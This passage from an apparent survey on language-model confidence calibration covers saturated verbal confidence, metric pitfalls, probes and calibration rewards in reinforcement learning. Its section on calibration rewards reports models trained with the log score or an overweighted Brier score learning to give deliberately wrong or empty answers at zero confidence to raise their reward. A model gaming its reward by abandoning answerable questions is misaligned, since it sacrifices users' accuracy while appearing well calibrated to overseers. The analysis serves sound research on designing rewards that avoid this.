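The Brier score can understate how much information is lost by rounding confidences near 0 or 1. Suppose a well-calibrated model states 0.96 for 500 answers and 0.998 for 500 others. On average, 20 answers in the first group and 1 in the second will be wrong, so a user who checks the first group finds nearly all the errors. Rounding to tenths turns every value into 1. The Brier score rises by only 0.0008, but AUROC drops from 0.73 to 0.5. The user can no longer tell the groups apart, and checking 500 answers at random finds only about half the errors. The log score becomes infinite because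 the 21 wrong answers now have a stated confidence of 1.

The same kind of merger does little harm in the middle of the scale. If the two groups had true probabilities of 0.46 and 0.54, rounding both to 0.5 would worsen the Brier score by 0.0016, twice as much as in the earlier example. But checking the less certain group would find 270 errors, compared with 250 from checking at random. The risk of error differs by a factor of 1.2 between these groups, compared with 20 between the groups at 0.96 and 0.998. *Precision of Sets of Forecasts* therefore proposes measuring precision in bits instead of steps of probability.

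A scale with smaller steps at its ends preserves most of the useful information. The US Director of National Intelligence recommends seven verbal categories that are narrow at the extremes, with "almost certain" covering only 95% to 99%. When Friedman and colleagues rounded forecasts to these categories instead of seven equal ones, the superforecasters' average loss from rounding fell from 40% to 6%. For language models, rounding to tenths is fine between about 0.1 and 0.9 if a difference of a few points wouldn't change what the user does. On a test where a model gets nearly everything right, most honest confidence values lie above 0.9, and the useful distinctions are between 0.95, 0.99 and 0.999.

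## Repeated confidence values in language models

A prompt that asks for a whole-number percentage allows 101 answers, but language models use few of them. Dai and Wang counted the confidence values that six models stated on about 3,100 questions covering general knowledge, grade-school mathematics and common misconceptions. No model used more than 28 different values, and each model's three most common values made up at least 78% of its answers.

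| Model | Most common value | Share of answers | Accuracy at that value | Share of top three values | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42% | 85% | 85% | 0.88 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 36% | 79% | 78% | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51% | 83% | 89% | 0.82 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 39% | 76% | 82% | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68% | 79% | 92% | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 56% | 71% | 90% | 0.74 |

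This crowding at high values is called saturation. The AUROC column shows that saturated confidence can still separate right answers from wrong ones fairly well. The accuracy figures are less certain, because GPT-5.2's overall 78% on grade-school mathematics looks too low for such a capable model.

Models still give mostly round numbers when the scale changes. On a scale from 0 to 73, between 71% and 83% of each model's values were multiples of five. When the scale ran from 60 ("no confidence") to 100, their values clustered closer to the top instead of spreading out. Random sampling made little difference for GPT-5.2, which still gave multiples of five 88% of the time. Dai and Wang suggest that models give round numbers so often because these are common in training text.

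### Small models and the validity screen

Smaller models state near-maximum confidence even more often. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, gave 524 trivia questions to seven open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. On average, 91.7% of a model's stated confidences were 95 or above, with individual models ranging from 72.4% to 96.8%. Two models, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, never stated a confidence below 50. A calibration test detects a habit of stating 95%, or any other constant value, only if the model's accuracy is far from that value.

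Cacioli argues that saturation is a failure of validity and not of calibration. The idea comes from personality testing, where psychologists check whether someone's responses are usable before they interpret the scores. Cacioli's screen counts a confidence of at least 50% as high and anything lower as low, then sorts the answers into four cells: correct or wrong, with high or low confidence. The main steps are:

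1. If the model uses fewer than three distinct values, or more than 95% of its answers fall on one side of the cutoff, its confidence is invalid.
2. If any cell holds fewer than five answers, there is too little data for a verdict.
3. If at least half the correct answers have low confidence, the confidence is invalid.
4. If at least 95% of the wrong answers have high confidence, the confidence is invalid, because it flags at most one error in 20.
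5. If low confidence is more common among correct answers than among wrong ones, by more than 0.05, the confidence is invalid because it points the wrong way.

Steps 3 to 5 also require a confidence interval that supports the verdict. If the interval is too wide, the result is "indeterminate". All seven models failed at the first step.

Relabelling can't help a model that gives every answer the same confidence, because its values don't put the answers in any order. That is the argument for calling this a validity failure, but the screen also rejects models that use more than one value. It would reject model C from the 100-question example because both of its values, 0.99 and 0.7, are above the cutoff. Relabelling turns model C into model A, which has an AUROC of 0.81. The screen would also reject model A, because it uses only two values.

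The seven models' confidence wasn't truly constant either. Their AUROC ranged from 0.527 to 0.683, and constant confidence would give exactly 0.5. The screen therefore shows that a 50% cutoff was useless for these models, but not that their confidence contained no information. Comparing accuracy on answers at the confidence ceiling with accuracy on answers below it would be a fairer test.

The study is also limited to small models with compressed weights and to one set of trivia questions. Each model always produced its most likely output, without random sampling. Cacioli used one prompt that asked for confidence as a number and another that asked for one of ten verbal classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". With the verbal prompt, five of the seven models got fewer than 5% of the questions right, perhaps because the prompt told them to rate "the answer above" without first asking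 for an answer.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) used a similar set of classes but included the model's earlier answer in the prompt. Its main model, Gemma 3 27B, used both ends of the scale, but the upper end more often. It had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71. Saturation therefore isn't inevitable, although the two studies differ in model size and prompt.

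Rewording the request alone may not fix this. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy. Rephrasing the request as a question about percentages changed the gap by less than 10 points for four of the five models. Stated confidence was also 25 to 60 points higher than the probability the models assigned to their own answers. In the worst cases, a model spread its probability over several options but still stated high confidence.

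### AUROC when most answers tie

Saturation also makes AUROC harder to interpret. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 600 are correct. It states 95% for 900 of them and 70% for the other 100, of which 90 are wrong. Of the 240,000 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, 77% are ties, which count as half. When a model uses only two values, the sum simplifies to

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac12 + \frac{h-f}{2}$$

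where $h$ is the share of correct answers that have the higher value and $f$ is the share of wrong answers that have it. Here $h = 590/600 \approx 0.983$ and $f = 310/400 = 0.775$, so AUROC is about 0.60.

The AUROC is better than chance only because of the 100 answers at 70%. A user who checks those finds 90 errors, but the other 310 errors are among 900 answers with identical confidence, so the user can only search for them at random. Another model could have the same AUROC by ranking all 1,000 answers slightly better than chance, which would help a user who can check several hundred.

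In six of the seven small models, only 3% to 13% of answers fell below the ceiling, and Cacioli attributes the AUROC to these answers. Some of it may also come from differences within the ceiling, which covers everything from 95 to 100. Answers at 95 and 100 both count as saturated, but they don't tie when the AUROC is calculated.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, measure saturation by the share of answer pairs in which the two confidences differ. The share is 0 if every answer has the same confidence and 1 if no value repeats. In the example with 1,000 answers it is 0.18, which would warn a reader that the AUROC depends on a small group of answers.

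### Accuracy-rejection curves

Repeated confidence values can distort another common score, the area under the accuracy-rejection curve (AUARC), far more. The curve plots the accuracy of the answers a user keeps against the share rejected, with the least confident answers rejected first. AUARC is the curve's average height, and higher is better.

When a model states few different confidence values, a user who rejects its least confident answers has only a few cutoffs to choose from. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) had Qwen3-32B label 872 film reviews as positive or negative. The model stated only eight different confidence values, between 60% and 98%, and more than half the time it stated 95%. Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of the labels left the rest 97.9% accurate. The next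 possible cutoff rejected 39.7% and left the rest 98.7% accurate. A user who needs 98% accuracy therefore has to reject 39.7% of the labels, although a straight line between the two points would suggest that rejecting about 26% is enough.

Merdjanovska and colleagues found that researchers often use software that draws these straight lines. They recommend steps instead, so that accuracy stays level until the next real cutoff. The choice reversed much of their ranking of five methods, averaged over four classification tasks:

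| Confidence method for Qwen3-32B | AUARC with straight lines | AUARC with steps |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four sampled answers | 0.808 (1st) | 0.683 (5th) |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 (2nd) | 0.713 (4th) |
| Stated confidence in the better of two guesses | 0.757 (3rd) | 0.731 (2nd) |
| Average of four stated confidences | 0.741 (4th) | 0.734 (1st) |
| Probability of the label's token | 0.723 (5th) | 0.723 (3rd) |

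The first method, consistency sampling, asks the model for the label four times and uses the share of responses that match the most common one as the confidence. This share can take only a few values. Token probabilities rarely repeat, so the choice between lines and steps doesn't affect them.

The main distortion probably comes from the last line of the curve. By convention, the curve ends at an accuracy of 1 when the user rejects everything, so this line climbs from the last real cutoff to a perfect accuracy that no cutoff reaches. The lines between real cutoffs are less of a problem, because a user could get close to them by rejecting some of the tied answers at random.

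Models A and B show how much this can matter. Model B states 0.6 for every answer, so it has no real cutoffs. With lines, its curve runs straight from 0.6 to 1 and its AUARC is 0.8. With steps, its AUARC is 0.6. Model A gets 0.85 with lines and 0.75 with steps. If model A added tiny random decimals to its confidences, almost every answer would have its own cutoff. Its AUARC with lines would then fall to about 0.81, and it would lose most of its lead over model B even though the decimals neither add nor remove information.

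Merdjanovska and colleagues also tested random confidence, which had an AUARC of 0.652, roughly the model's average accuracy. A constant confidence value would score about the same if the curve were drawn with steps. If it were drawn with straight lines, the same calculation gives about $(0.652 + 1)/2 \approx 0.83$, which is higher than any of the five real methods in the table.

### Random confidence as a baseline

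The random baseline also shows how little ECE can reveal about stated confidence. For Qwen3-32B, random numbers between 0 and 1 had a slightly better ECE than stated confidence (0.223 against 0.235), but a clearly worse AUROC (0.482 against 0.661). For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older closed model, stated confidence was better than random numbers on both ECE (0.184 against 0.225) and AUROC (0.691 against 0.494).

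The ECE of the random numbers is oddly low, however. Numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 are on average about 0.27 away from an accuracy of 0.65, so their ECE should be at least that high. With an ECE of 0.27, random confidence would score only about 0.04 worse than Qwen3-32B's stated confidence, even though the stated confidence carries some information and the random numbers carry none.

### Is the information inside the model?

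A model that states 95% confidence almost every time may still contain information about which answers are wrong. Researchers look for this information with probes. A probe is a simple formula, fitted to graded answers, that uses a model's internal activations to predict whether an answer is correct.

In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) fitted probes to five open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The table compares the probes with the confidence the models stated after answering.

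| Questions | Change in ECE | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | −0.17 | +0.10 |
| Mathematics | −0.06 | +0.07 |
| Logic | −0.18 | +0.15 |

The AUROC gains are stronger evidence than the lower ECE, which may come largely from better labels that a probe learns from the graded answers. The same caution applies to *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), which studies an 8-billion-parameter model that answers questions about future events. Answers with a stated confidence of 0.93 were right 70% of the time. A probe had an ECE of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for stated confidence.

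In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) studied how models with 7 to 8 billion parameters internally represent accuracy and stated confidence. In Qwen2.5-7B, the output of a probe for accuracy correlated at 0.80 with the share of repeated attempts that were correct. A second probe, which predicted stated confidence, relied on an almost perpendicular direction in the model's activations (cosine similarity below 0.04). Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has information about its accuracy but doesn't use it when it states its confidence.

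That conclusion is plausible, but perpendicular directions don't prove it. Two such probes can still give correlated readings if the activations along their directions tend to rise and fall together. A successful probe also doesn't show that the rest of the model uses what the probe detects.

Interventions provide more direct evidence. Miao and Ungar shifted activations along a direction that separated high from low stated confidence, and the stated numbers rose or fell accordingly. Kumaran and colleagues copied the activations just after the answer in a high-confidence case into a low-confidence one, which raised stated confidence. The reverse swap lowered it. They also found that these activations predicted stated confidence better than the answer's token probabilities alone did. So Gemma 3 27B does evaluate its answer before it states a number, even if the number doesn't reflect some of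 the model's information about correctness.

Outside researchers can't run such experiments on closed models, but the confidence these models state does carry information. Kale compared the confidence that GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated before and after solving mathematics problems. Average AUROC rose from 0.61 to 0.77, so the later ratings reflected information the models gained by working through the problems.

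Results from ffrench-Constant and colleagues on their 200 private questions support the same conclusion. Claude Opus 4.6 had an accuracy of 76.0% and a Brier score of 0.103. If it had given 76% confidence on every question, its Brier score would have been 0.182, so its Brier skill score is about 0.44. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gave a confidence of 100 on two thirds of Dai and Wang's questions, has a skill score of about 0.28. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite has a skill score of about −0.48, so it would have done much better by giving a constant confidence equal to its accuracy. The positive skill scores may partly reflect the design of the test, because a model could raise its score just by recognising the practically unknowable questions.

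### Recovering finer values

If a model's output probabilities are available, a developer can recover finer values from the digits of the stated number. A model that writes "95" might have given the digit 9 a probability of 0.7, and 8 and 7 probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1. Merdjanovska and colleagues average over these alternatives:

$$\text{confidence} = \sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d\,P(\text{tens digit}=d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,P(\text{units digit}=d)$$

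In this example, the tens digit contributes $63 + 16 + 7 = 86$. If the units digit is 5 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, it contributes 4, and the confidence becomes 90%. The method is approximate because the probabilities for the units digit apply only when the tens digit is 9, the one the model wrote.

On the four classification tasks, the number of distinct values rose from at most 12 per task to at least 630. AUARC with steps improved from 0.713 to 0.736, but AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, and ECE barely changed. The extra digits therefore added little information about which labels were wrong, but they did give users more cutoffs. For the film reviews, a user could reach 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of the labels instead of 39.7%.

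Few of the newest closed models return token probabilities. According to *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026), OpenAI was the only laboratory whose newest models still returned them in August 2026. Its models from the GPT-5.1 line onward did so only with reasoning switched off. Google had withdrawn them for every Gemini generation after 2.5.

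Averaging several stated confidences works without token probabilities. With four samples, Merdjanovska and colleagues got an AUARC of 0.734 and an AUROC of 0.678, about as good as the digit method. However, averaging used 6.8 times as many tokens as asking for the label alone, compared with 1.7 times for the digit method.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin instead compare the model's confidence in its answer with its confidence in alternatives. They suspect that a model tends to accept any claim on a subject it knows little about. It might give 60% to the claim that an actor was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% to 1990. Their method has four steps:

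1. The model answers the question and generates several alternative answers.
2. It rates each one separately, without seeing the others.
3. The developer divides the confidence in the original answer by the total confidence in all the answers, if that total exceeds 1. A second model reduces the weight of alternatives that overlap.
4. The developer averages the result with the share of sampled answers that agree with the original.

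With only the two birth years, step 3 would lower the model's confidence from 60% to 50%. A third option at 60% would lower it to 33%. If the model rejects all the alternatives, its confidence stays the same.

For Qwen3-8B on trivia questions, the first three steps reduced ECE from 0.310 to 0.232 and raised AUROC from 0.791 to 0.870. Adding step 4 reduced ECE to 0.117 but lowered AUROC slightly, to 0.857. The gain in information is real, but the method takes ten calls to the model per question.

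The results were less encouraging for GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA when the method couldn't use token probabilities. The baseline asked the model for ten guesses and their probabilities in a single response. The full method cut ECE from the baseline's 0.338 to 0.161, but AUROC fell from 0.632 to 0.605. Agreement among sampled answers had a worse ECE than the full method (0.220) but a much better AUROC (0.750). Choosing by ECE would therefore have favored the full method, even though it was the worst of the three at distinguishing correct answers from errors.

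Fine-tuning can also bring out information that a model doesn't normally state. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) studied Gemma 3 4B, whose stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554 on trivia questions. Probes reached AUROCs between 0.619 and 0.837. Cacioli had the model answer each of 2,000 training questions ten times, then trained it to state a confidence based on how many of the ten answers were correct.

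The preregistered version of the experiment failed. It kept only questions where the model's most common answer was correct, so nearly all the training targets were high, and AUROC fell to 0.509. In a follow-up that Cacioli labels exploratory, training on all the questions raised AUROC to 0.774. When Cacioli shuffled the targets, AUROC was 0.501, so the gain didn't come from learning a new format.

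The fine-tuned model gave almost all its answers a confidence of either 5% or 95%. About half had 5%, and 22.3% of those were correct. Of the answers with 95%, 77.1% were correct. The model was still poorly calibrated, with an ECE of about 0.18, and its accuracy on the trivia questions fell from 57.2% to 49.7%. But its two values separated right answers from wrong ones better than the many values that Qwen3-32B's digit probabilities produced on the classification tasks. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but a model doesn't need many confidence values to be informative, as long as it gives different ones to its right and wrong answers.

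## Training models on calibration rewards

Proper scoring rules reward honesty on the assumption that the forecaster can't affect the outcome. A weather forecaster can't change whether it rains, but a language model chooses its own answers and can deliberately give a wrong one. If it gives a nonsense answer and states a confidence of 0, it gets the best possible Brier score on that question, which is 0. Doing this on every question would give it perfect calibration and an accuracy of zero.

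An evaluator would notice an accuracy of zero, but the same trick can harm training. In reinforcement learning, the model answers each training question several times, a program gives each response a reward, and the training algorithm makes responses with higher rewards more likely. If wrong answers with a confidence of 0 earn a good reward, the model will give more of them, even without any plan to cheat.

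### A reward for correctness and calibration

Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A guess then costs nothing, and the model gains nothing by admitting doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the Brier score from this reward. They call the method RLCR, for "reinforcement learning with calibration rewards". With $y$ equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ as the stated confidence, the reward is

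$$R = y - (q-y)^2$$

At full confidence, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1. At a confidence of 0, both earn 0. Suppose an answer has a chance $p$ of being correct. The Brier score is proper, so the model does best by stating $p$, and its expected penalty is then $p(1-p)$. Its expected reward is

$$p - p(1-p) = p^2$$

This rises with $p$, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating the true chance that it is correct. Any answer with some chance of being correct earns more than a deliberately wrong one, which earns 0.

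The incentive to improve accuracy is weak on hard questions, though. Raising the chance of success from 0 to 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the expected reward, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17. Under ordinary training, either improvement would add 0.1.

### When a wrong answer pays better

RLCR's guarantee depends on how much weight the Brier score gets. If a developer subtracts $k$ times the Brier score, the expected reward for an honest model becomes

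$$p - k\,p(1-p) = p(1-k+kp)$$

With double weight ($k=2$), the expected reward for an honest attempt is $p(2p-1)$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below 0.5. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 gets a reward of 0, so it beats an honest attempt at any question the model would probably get wrong. More generally, the deliberately wrong answer has a higher expected reward whenever $p$ is below $1 - 1/k$. If the Brier score is the whole reward, the wrong answer does better unless the model is certain to be right.

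The log score causes the same problem at its ordinary weight, because the expected reward is then $p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$, which is negative when $p$ is below about 0.65.

| Chance of being correct | Correctness only | Minus Brier score | Minus twice the Brier score | Minus log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (deliberately wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
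| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

The example with 100 questions shows how this affects the usual scores. Model A honestly states a confidence of 0.9 on the 50 easy questions and 0.3 on the 50 hard ones. A model D could treat the easy questions the same way but give a nonsense answer to every hard one, with a confidence of 0.

| | Model A | Model D |
|---|---|---|
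| Accuracy | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| Brier skill score | 0.375 | 0.82 |
| AUROC | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Average reward, minus Brier score | 0.45 | 0.405 |
| Average reward, minus twice the Brier score | 0.30 | 0.36 |

Model D gives 15 fewer correct answers than model A, yet it matches or beats model A on every measure of confidence. This differs from the gaming in earlier sections because model D's confidence does separate right answers from wrong ones better. But it does so only because the model gives wrong answers to questions it might have got right. AUROC and the skill score, which expose a model that states the same confidence for every answer, don't detect this. Neither do the truthful calibration measures in the next section, since a wrong answer with a confidence of 0 is perfectly calibrated.

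Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out which rewards avoid the problem. They write $f(c)$ and $g(c)$ for the rewards for correct and wrong answers given with confidence $c$. A reward avoids the problem if it is proper and if $f(c) \geq g(c)$ at the lowest possible confidence.

The second condition follows from how the expected reward changes. As an honest model's chance $p$ of being correct rises, its expected reward changes at the rate $f(p)-g(p)$. Under a proper reward, higher confidence never lowers $f$ or raises $g$, so the gap between them is smallest at the bottom of the scale. If the gap isn't negative there, it isn't negative anywhere, so an answer that is more likely to be correct never has a lower expected reward.

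RLCR only just passes, because correct and wrong answers both earn 0 at a confidence of 0. It would fail if the Brier score had any more weight. With double weight, for example, a correct answer with a confidence of 0 would earn −1, while a wrong one would earn 0. The log score also fails, because the reward for a correct answer falls without limit as the confidence approaches 0.

Damani and colleagues had already proved a version of this result for rewards that add a fixed bonus for correctness to a proper score. Tan and colleagues allow the bonus to vary with confidence and show that every such reward is equivalent to an average of scores on exams with different penalties for wrong answers, plus a constant.

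### Do models find the trick?

Damani and colleagues built a small test in which a model should be able to raise its reward by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. The model sees up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and predicts the next one. The prompt also allows it to answer −1, which can never be correct, with a confidence of 0. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 of these problems.

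When the reward included the log score, the model soon answered −1 with a confidence of 0 nearly every time. Its accuracy was 0, but its Brier score and ECE were both 0.00. When the reward included the ordinary Brier score instead, the model kept making real predictions and got 34.4% right, with a Brier score of 0.22 and an ECE of 0.02. The test shows that the incentive works as the theory predicts, but the prompt had already suggested this strategy to the model.

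The trick didn't appear when Damani and colleagues used the log score on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. The model reached an accuracy of 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for RLCR, and its ECE was 0.07. Yet the trick should have increased the model's reward, because the training set left out some of the relevant paragraphs. On similar questions, the RLCR model was right only 44.4% of the time, well below the log score's threshold of 0.65. They suspect that the outcome depends on the data and the model's size.

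Tan and colleagues did find it on a similar dataset, using a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. Each question came with supporting paragraphs, but two were missing, which made the question harder if they were relevant.

| Reward | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, medium | Accuracy, hard | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 0.549 | 0.551 | 0.529 |
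| Minus Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 0.204 | 0.064 | 0.747 |
| Minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.119 | 0.041 | 0.890 |
| Minus log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.042 | 0.024 | 0.968 |

Doubling the weight of the Brier score made the model lose 16% of its correct answers on easy questions and 54% on hard ones. With the log score, it lost 68% and 90%. Yet the Brier score, ECE and AUROC all improved, as they did for model D. Even the Brier skill score rose, from about 0.16 with the RLCR reward to 0.42 with the doubled Brier weight and 0.52 with the log score.

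Subtracting the Brier score from accuracy gives a better comparison, because the result reflects lost accuracy as well as inaccurate confidence. The RLCR reward scores highest at 0.213, followed by the double-weight version at 0.168, the log score at 0.054, and training on correctness alone at −0.128.

When the reward was only the Brier score or the log score, accuracy fell to 0.03% or less on every dataset and at every difficulty level. Damani and colleagues saw the same collapse with the Brier score alone, even though they started from a model that ordinary training had already made accurate. That model ended up giving empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0.

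Selective failure is harder to notice than total collapse because, as Tan and colleagues point out, overall accuracy can rise during training while the model gives up on some questions. It is also hard to predict. On one set of mathematics problems, doubling the Brier score's weight barely affected accuracy, even though the model got only about a third of the hard problems right. On another set, DeepMath-103K, the same reward reduced accuracy to almost zero.

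In the last stage of training, the small Qwen model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Users who would rather have no answer than a probable error might welcome that, and the doubled Brier score would suit them fairly well because its threshold is 0.5. But the score is a poor choice for developers who want the model to get better at hard questions, because a model that stops attempting them also stops producing the occasional correct answers it could learn from.

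Even rewards that meet the conditions may give models too little incentive to attempt hard questions. Tan and colleagues used a second model to count how often Qwen 3 (4B) declined to answer such questions. It declined 27% of the time before training, 6% after training on correctness alone, and 25% after training with the RLCR reward. Accuracy on these questions was 18.9% with RLCR and 21.3% with the correctness reward, while accuracy on easy questions was nearly equal. The small reward for low-probability successes could explain this, but the experiment didn't test that.

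Developers can also make the log score safe by lowering its weight and excluding extreme confidence values. If confidence can't go below 1/203, or about 0.005, the second condition holds for any weight up to $1/\ln 202$, or about 0.19. With this weight, the small Qwen model's accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary training at all three difficulty levels.

Safe rewards can still differ in which errors they penalize most. The Brier score penalizes overconfidence and underconfidence equally, but Tan and colleagues constructed others that penalize one less than the other. The resulting models mostly leaned in the expected direction. One exception was on the questions with missing paragraphs, where a reward that penalized overconfidence less produced a model whose average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 0.013, compared with 0.061 for the RLCR reward. Meeting the conditions also does not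 guarantee that training goes well. On DeepMath-103K, one reward that met them cut accuracy on easy problems from 53% to 33%.

### How much of RLCR's gain a constant explains

RLCR prevents a model from increasing its reward with wrong answers, but the model could still learn to state its average accuracy as its confidence on every question. Damani and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 HotpotQA questions that included all the relevant paragraphs. After ordinary training, its accuracy was 63.0%, its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37, and its AUROC was 0.50. A model with the same accuracy that always stated 100% confidence would get the same scores, because 37% of its answers would be wrong and each would add a full point to the total that the Brier score averages.

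RLCR lowered the ECE to 0.03 and the Brier score to 0.21. At RLCR's accuracy of 62.1%, a constant confidence of 0.621 would have a Brier score of $0.621 \times 0.379 \approx 0.235$. Replacing 100% confidence with that constant would therefore achieve about 0.135 of the 0.16 improvement in Brier score, or roughly 85%, and all of the improvement in ECE.

The remaining 0.025 reflects information about individual answers. It is small but probably real, since the Brier score has a margin of error of about 0.01. AUROC rose to 0.69, and none of that rise can come from stating a constant confidence. The model also spread its confidence over a wide range, with many values between 0.4 and 0.8.

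The table compares other training methods and models on the same test. The fifth column gives the Brier score each model would get if it always stated a confidence equal to its accuracy.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Constant's Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.233 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.235 | 0.69 |
| Correctness, then Brier reward on confidence | 62.0% | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.236 | 0.53 |
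| Correctness, with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.233 | 0.66 |
| RLCR on OLMo-2-7B | 61.3% | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.237 | 0.58 |
| RLCR on Qwen3-8B | 61.8% | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.236 | 0.58 |

The third and fourth methods guard against deliberate errors by separating the confidence from the answer. In the third, Damani and colleagues first trained the model for correctness, then applied the Brier reward only to the text after the answer, where the model discusses its uncertainty and states a confidence. This preserved accuracy and reduced ECE from 0.37 to 0.08. But AUROC rose only from 0.50 to 0.53, so the result is hard to distinguish from stating the same confidence for every answer.

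The fourth method is supervised learning with a proper score. A second 7-billion-parameter model reads the first model's answers and learns to predict which are correct, using the log score as its loss. It can't change the answers, so it can't improve its score by making them worse. It did almost as well as RLCR on HotpotQA, but less well on six other datasets, where its average AUROC was 0.58, compared with 0.68 for RLCR. The method also requires running two large models.

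Damani and colleagues also mention an earlier approach in which one model answers questions, and its reward depends on how confident a second model, the listener, judges it to be.

The last two rows limit how far the main result generalizes. On OLMo-2-7B, RLCR's Brier score is about the same as the constant's, and on Qwen3-8B it is clearly worse. Both RLCR scores are still much better than the 0.38 and 0.36 that the models got after ordinary training.

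### Other datasets

The six other datasets included obscure facts, science and mathematics. RLCR had an average Brier score of 0.21 on them, compared with 0.46 for ordinary training. This was better than the score of about 0.25 that the model would get by always stating its average accuracy across all six datasets as its confidence. But it was worse than the average of about 0.17 that the model would get by stating its accuracy on each dataset for every question in that dataset. The second comparison is demanding, because the RLCR model had trained only on HotpotQA and had no feedback on the other datasets.

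On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, ECE and Brier score gave a misleading ranking. The model with ordinary training stated confidence between 85% and 100% on every question and happened to get 90.8% right. It scored better than RLCR on both ECE (0.09 against 0.30) and Brier score (0.09 against 0.17). But its AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance, while RLCR's was 0.73. Damani and colleagues call the overconfident model's apparent calibration a "spurious correlation".

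When a model trained with RLCR answered a question several times, weighting each answer by its stated confidence gave higher average accuracy across seven datasets than a simple majority vote. A model that always stated the same confidence would have gained nothing from this weighting, because every vote would have counted equally.

### Confidence values that training rarely tries

A model can learn only from the confidence values it states during training. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per question from three open models before any reward training. The models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of the responses and were highly confident even when they were wrong.

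They then trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR and two related methods. During training, ECE fell from 0.24–0.26 to 0.08–0.14, but AUROC also fell, from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68. The models' stated confidence moved closer to their average accuracy but became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

The final test results are more encouraging, with RLCR raising average AUROC from 0.72 to 0.82 across eight mathematics benchmarks. One possible reason for the difference from the training curves is that training discards questions the model always gets right or always gets wrong. These are the easiest questions to assign a high or low confidence, so the curves may understate what the model has learned.

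Wang and colleagues explain the slow progress with a short calculation. Suppose the model has already given its answer and now chooses among a few confidence values. It states value $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the value's expected reward is $u_i$, and the average reward over all values is $J$. Each value also has an adjustable score, called a logit, that determines its probability. The update to the logit of value $i$ is proportional to

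$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

The second factor measures how much better the value is than average, but the first makes the update small if the model rarely states that value. Suppose an answer has a 0.3 chance of being correct, and the model states either 0.95 or 0.3. If it states 0.3 only 2% of the time, the update in favour of 0.3 is about 0.008. If it states both equally often, the update is about 0.106, which is about 13 times as large.

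In practice, training estimates this average from a handful of responses. With eight responses to a question, a value that the model states 2% of the time has only a 15% chance of appearing. This suggests that a short training run may end before the values the model states have changed much. The model can still learn a rare value, since even a small update makes it a little more likely next time.

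Wang and colleagues' remedy is CalibSFT, the fine-tuning stage mentioned earlier. The model answers each training question 50 times. Each response gets a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's own result (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). On a question with a success rate of 0.6, correct responses get a target of 0.8 and wrong ones get 0.3. The average target is still 0.6, because $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.6$.

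Without balancing, 61% of the targets would be exactly 0 or 1, because the model gets many questions right every time or wrong every time. CalibSFT therefore trains on 34,900 examples, with the same number for each of 100 target values. The model learns the confidence from every example, but learns the reasoning and the answer only from correct ones, so that it doesn't copy its own mistakes.

The table shows averages for Qwen3-8B over the eight mathematics benchmarks and eight general ones.

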